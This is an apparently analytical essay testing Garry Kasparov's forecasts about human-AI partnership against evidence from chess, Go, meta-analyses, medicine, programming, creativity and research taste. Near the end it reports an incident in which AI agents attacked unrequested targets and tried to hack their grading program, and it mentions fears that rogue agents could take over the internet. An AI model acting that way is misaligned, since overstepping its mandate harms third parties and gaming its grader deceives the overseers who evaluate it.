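In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, a December 2018 editorial in *Science*, Kasparov admired AlphaZero's willingness to give up pieces for activity and was delighted that its style was dynamic, like his own. He thought ordinary programs reflected their programmers' priorities and prejudices, whereas AlphaZero's style reflected the truth about chess. He also wrote that machines could be the experts, not just tools for experts. This was a considerable change from 2017, when he had expected human experts to stay on as the machines' operators.

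Kasparov still saw a role for people, but a smaller one. Speaking in San Francisco in May 2018 about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned in the same way, he argued that only people can decide which problems a computer should solve. *Garry Kasparov Talks Artificial Intelligence, Deep Blue, and AlphaGo Zero* (Vanian, 2018) quotes him as saying that machines "will not know when they enter the territory of diminishing returns" and, of workers worried about redundancy, "We are being promoted." Recognizing diminishing returns is a poor example of something only people can do, because a program can play each new version of itself against the last one and stop training when the improvement becomes small. Choosing to build a Go program is a better example, but that takes very few people.

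### Whether engines made players more inventive

Machines may improve human play even if they no longer benefit from human help. The best evidence comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go engine to compare the player's chances of winning after each move with the chances after the engine's preferred move, simulating 58 billion game patterns. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman Go programs appeared in 2016. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

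A move counts as new if nobody has played it before, even if the player memorised it from an engine. A rise in novelty could therefore come from players inventing moves, copying them from engines, or both, so it may not support Kasparov's hope that machines would make people more creative.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that influenced its choices, and kept those that were rare in human games and that another program could learn. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions built around these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions, which required them to apply an idea rather than recall a solution. But the sample was tiny, and some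 of the gain may have come from practice.

Ordinary tournament preparation is less encouraging. Players were using computers to prepare well before engines were strong. In 1987, The New Atlantis recounts, Kasparov spent two days studying a database of his opponents' games before playing eight Germans at once, and won 7–1. Computers now also supply the moves. In a 2026 column for the Czech weekly Respekt, the Slovak grandmaster Ján Markoš complained that chess players hardly look for answers for themselves any more. The column's headline, *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, is more hopeful and suggests that chess players could show everyone else how to work with AI.

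Some of the best players are trying to avoid memorised lines. Magnus Carlsen promotes a format that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes most opening preparation useless. (Its promoters call it freestyle chess, but it is unrelated to the human-computer events of the same name.) Younger grandmasters look for moves that are hard for a person to answer, a difficulty that engines don't measure because their calculations are based on perfect replies, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*.

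Playing against a person's weaknesses is a skill that engines have not made obsolete, and the current world championship match has a good example. In the sixth game, Javokhir Sindarov surprised the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, with a risky opening and gave up a rook for a lesser piece on move 13. Gukesh came under pressure on the board and the clock, blundered on move 23, and lost two moves later, as Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes. Spectators cannot know how much of this Sindarov invented and how much he had checked with an engine at home, but either way he was playing against a person's weaknesses.

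### A sport and a job

Kasparov's claim that people go on valuing human performance has held up well in chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced its 100-millionth member in December 2022. That figure counts registered accounts, not active players, but it does not suggest a dying game. In June 2026, a single weekly issue of The Week in Chess collected 7,064 new games. Sindarov led the championship match by two wins at halfway, and Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) described the match to a general sports audience as "captivating". In 2018, Edmonds observed in *Escaping checkmate* that fans wanted to watch flawed humans fight it out. Both of Sindarov's wins came from his opponent's mistakes, of a kind no longer seen in the correspondence finals.

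Playing also has value in itself. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era* (2026), the grandmaster Judit Polgár and Ernő Rubik, who invented the Rubik's Cube, point out that robots solve puzzles more efficiently, but people enjoy working them out. People buy puzzles for the chance to do the thinking themselves, while an employer usually just wants it done.

Kasparov blurs this difference in his recent account of 1997, *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), where he calls himself the "first knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine". But he did not lose his job to IBM's machine, which never played another match. He remained world champion for three more years, until he lost the title to another person, Vladimir Kramnik. A translator, by contrast, does lose work when a client switches to a better and cheaper program.

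Human chess also survived because its rules ban help from machines. A grandmaster who consults an engine during a championship game is cheating, but accountants are free to use software, and one who refuses just works more slowly. Correspondence chess allows engines, so it is closer to ordinary work, and Edwards has called it a canary in the coal mine in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. It still attracts players, and entries for the preliminary stage of its world championship rose by almost 23 percent in 2026. But the federation could find only 15 players for its 34th final instead of the usual 17, and Tani can only hope to fill the next one.

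In *Gwern about centaurs*, posted by avturchin, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that human-computer chess teams were useful for barely a decade. A commenter objected there in 2018 that chess is too unlike other work to offer it any lesson, which may be true. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen should not have generalised from chess either, when it gave the answer they liked. He is right about the inconsistency. If chess is a guide to other work, its later results count as much as the 2005 tournament, and they suggest that a partnership can be real but temporary. Otherwise, Kasparov needs evidence from somewhere else.

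## The forecast in the years of generative AI

In 2017 Kasparov told Mols that his rule about process held in every field where people work with machines. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments outside chess, on tasks from identifying birds to writing stories. Most test only for augmentation, by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Far fewer experiments include the AI working alone, which is the comparison needed to test Claim 2.

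### Teams of people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared scores using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. On average, the teams scored 0.64 above people alone, which would put the average team above about 74 percent of unaided people if scores follow a bell curve. But the teams also scored an average of 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone.

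The result depended on which partner was stronger. Teams gained 0.46 over people alone when the people were better than the AI, but lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the teams, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time at each of two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help. With pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help. To raise the AI's 73 percent to 90, the people looking at birds must have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes. The people judging reviews must have overruled at least 5 percent of its correct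 answers, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

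A small part of that loss is a statistical artefact, because the higher of two measured averages is often inflated by chance. For two equally good groups of 50 people, this would account for only about 0.08. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 at each stage by hand. Still, two largely separate sets of studies show an effect in the same direction.

Kasparov could reply that averaging the results of good and bad processes does not test a rule about good ones. The 2026 analysis gives him some support. Teams compared more favourably with their stronger member working alone when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. Dividing the work also leaves the machine to do its share alone, whereas the two amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament checked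 their engines' advice move by move.

Medical diagnosis was one of Kasparov's examples in the talk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that AI can augment radiologists, but it did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

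In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), Kasparov said he would rather see an experienced nurse use a powerful radiology system than a top professor, because the professor would want to challenge it. He thought a good operator understands that he or she must add "only a little bit". The worry about people overruling correct answers is sensible, but this is an odd defence of a lasting partnership, because if the ideal operator adds only a little now, a better machine may soon leave nothing to add. He compared the human role to shifting the aim of a powerful rifle by a millimetre, but a millimetre in the wrong direction would also spoil the shot.

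### Programming and the chess precedent

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has drawn the opposite lesson from chess. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that programmers and AI were in a "centaur phase", in which the pair does better than either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he cited chess, where a person checking a machine's moves could once beat a machine playing on its own but no longer can.

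That is a fair summary of what happened in chess, but his timetable for programming deserves some caution. His company, Anthropic, sells AI that writes code. He had predicted at Davos that AI could do most or all of software engineering within six to twelve months, yet Quartz found that Anthropic's open engineering roles had risen 170 percent since January 2025, by one tracker's count. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, explaining the hiring: "Someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams". Cherny added that engineers also have to decide what to build next.

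Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a better argument for a continuing human role than job vacancies at a fast-growing company, which don't show that people improve the AI's code. He expects people to hand over any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He writes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers. They ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off.

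Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more dramatic change, with the company's engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The two accounts are compatible, since the value of the code need not have grown as much as its volume. If Narayanan is right, programmers will keep a role for some time, but not the one Kasparov had in mind. ZackS improved the machines' moves, whereas these engineers mostly decide what the machines should work on and what to do with the result.

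### Creative work

In claim 3, Kasparov assigned menial thinking to machines and creative work to people. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies that compared separate groups, with 8,214 participants in total. Some tasks were short tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick, and others involved coming up with stories, products or business ideas. AI alone and people alone were about equally creative (g = −0.05). People with AI did somewhat better than people without it (g = 0.27).

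The ideas of people who used AI were also much more alike (−0.86 for diversity). Each person may get a better idea from the AI, but the suggestions overlap when everybody consults similar models. A writer finishing one story benefits, but an editor choosing among a hundred may have a worse selection.

Professional Go players, by contrast, tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. Competition may explain the difference. A Go player gains from surprising an opponent who has studied the same program, but a participant in a creativity experiment has no reason to care what the others wrote.

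Many of the studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the result probably understates what AI can do now. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues still found that people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks, while AI did much better than people on decisions. Published experiments lag behind the newest models, but even these results show that creative work is not exclusive to humans.

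A version of Kasparov's forecast might still hold within a single piece of work. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that making a picture takes some inspiration and then a lot of routine detail work, which AI can do. On creation tasks, human-AI teams outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by an average effect size of 0.19, but that average came from only 34 comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

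By 2021 Kasparov had changed how he divided work between people and machines. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021), in *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It*, assigned AI to "closed" systems with clear rules, such as an assembly line, and people to "open" ones, where unexpected events call for imagination and judgment. This improves on the division between menial and creative work, which gave machines whatever seemed dull. But generative AI writes stories and business plans, and neither has fixed rules. The article's examples of successful teamwork, León and the 2005 freestyle tournament, came from chess, which is a closed system.

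In a mid-2026 interview for the Washington Post, the journalist Damir Marusic asked Kasparov whether recent developments had changed his mind. Kasparov said the previous six months had increasingly confirmed his original view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026) contains the exchange in Greek. Kasparov's main reason was Moravec's paradox, which holds that things people find hard, such as chess, are fairly easy to automate, while things a small child does without effort, such as walking or picking up an object, are very hard to automate.

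The paradox gives little support to claim 3. If chess is easier to automate than picking up a cup, machines may well take over the interesting work first and leave people the chores. Some of the examples are also out of date. Phones have recognised their owners' faces for years, and a reader of *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) pointed out that a robot in China had run 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record.

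Kasparov was blunter about jobs in 2020 than in the talk. He told Wired that only 4 percent of American jobs require human creativity and called the other 96 percent "zombie jobs", already dead but not yet recognized as such. He said society had spent decades training people to act like computers and could hardly complain when computers took over.

He gave no source for the 4 percent, and the figure makes his forecast harder to believe. If even a tenth of the people in other jobs moved into creative ones, the number of creative jobs would have to more than triple. He hesitantly suggested that a universal basic income might support those left behind, which was more specific than the "safety cushions" of 2017. With such an income, people could be creative without anyone paying them for it. That may be the most plausible reading of claim 3, but the outcome would then depend on taxes and politics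 at least as much as on technology.

### Choosing the questions

In the same interview, Kasparov said that David Silver, who created AlphaZero, had never answered his question about whether machines can set their own goals. Silver talked about subgoals, which Kasparov considered different. Kasparov said that people set goals and look for ways to achieve them, while a machine can only look for ways to achieve them. He also doubted that machines could transfer knowledge from one open-ended field to another. That doubt no longer holds, since a single model can now write stories, program and plan research, but the question about goals is harder to settle.

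AI's successes in mathematics do not show whether the forecast was right, because people had posed the problems. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Maier (2026) noted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Correcting the experts' expectations is more than routine work, but they had been asking the question for decades.

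Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this use of AI. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

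This fits the weaker version of claim 4, that people should decide what machines are for. Nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf, so mathematicians who want understanding will still have something to do, however good the machines become. But people at AI companies chose the benchmark, so mathematicians did not control the goal even though humans still set it.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested something closer to choosing questions. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measured the last two on eight AI research tasks. The person or model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on one processor. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at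 places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

The score is a ratio of computing times:

expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, for the same result

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the computing time, and it cost about a thirtieth as much. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The best models' scores on this measure have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

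In 2018 Kasparov said that machines would not know when they had reached diminishing returns. Deciding which experiment is still worth running takes much the same judgment, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's study an AI did it more efficiently than the best expert. But Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem in advance for every task and deliberately chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, which a researcher deciding whether a problem deserves five years of work does not get.

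*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closest to testing the choice of problems. It compares research that AI agents propose with the papers that researchers later released. A match shows only that the AI anticipated what people would do, so experts also judged the ideas that did not match, without knowing whether they came from a person or an AI. They thought the AI proposals were less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their ideas had already lasted long enough to become papers, while researchers might have dropped some of the AI's ideas early on. Even so, it is some evidence that in late 2026 people still had better judgment about what to study.

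In the mid-2026 interview, Kasparov argued that nobody knows what intelligence is, including those who predict superintelligence. He may be right, but this ignorance is no evidence for his claim that machines will "never" choose goals. It supports Hanson's objection to over-generalising from Deep Blue at least as well as it supports Kasparov.

### The call for a slowdown

Kasparov has worried less than many people about the speed of AI. In 2020 he told Wired that when people complained it was moving too fast, he answered, "no, no, it's too slow".

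On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for a slower pace of AI development in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ball (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei had thought a 2023 call for a pause premature, but two developments changed his mind. First, AI systems across the industry were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

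Kasparov responded with an essay five days later. He accepted that the risks were serious but thought the public was hearing too much about them and too little about the benefits. He pointed to personalised cancer vaccines that had passed their final trials, and to driverless cars, which he said were much safer than cars with human drivers. He wanted a leader to make the case for AI as Kennedy had for the moon landing, and he complained that a proposed moratorium on data centres would halt scientific progress.

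These are real benefits, and advocates of a slowdown should consider the harm of delaying them. But the driverless car is a strange example for Kasparov to use, because its safety record does not depend on a human partner at the wheel.

Kasparov's main argument against holding back was still that other countries, in this case authoritarian ones, would carry on. That is a good objection to stopping, but Amodei had asked for a slowdown. A country with a lead can slow down somewhat without losing it, by an amount that depends on the size of the lead.

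Kasparov also thought predictions of catastrophe were "light on specifics". He compared AI's advice on biological weapons to bomb recipes on the internet, which don't supply the ingredients, and he wanted the authorities to watch for suspicious purchases. This is reasonable for biology, though such safeguards take time to build, which is a reason to go more slowly. Watching for purchases doesn't help against a swarm of agents, which needs computers but no laboratory. Amodei was specific about that danger in his essay and cited a case.

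The same case is evidence against a remark Kasparov made in 2020 and repeated in the Washington Post interview, that humans still have a "monopoly on evil" and machines only amplify what people do. Evil may require a person, but the agents did harm that nobody intended, so catching bad actors would not have prevented it.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite its chief executive's appeal. Kasparov could take this acceleration as proof that progress is inevitable. But his 2017 advice assumed fairly slow progress, and that assumption no longer holds.

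Narayanan would regulate AI systems that design and build their successors with nobody involved, rather than AI progress as a whole. He does not think an intelligence explosion is close, and he considers it good that AI needs people between tasks, because this gives them regular chances to keep control. They would lose those chances if AI built its successors alone. Such a rule would not affect Kasparov's examples of cancer vaccines and driverless cars, since neither required AI to do this.
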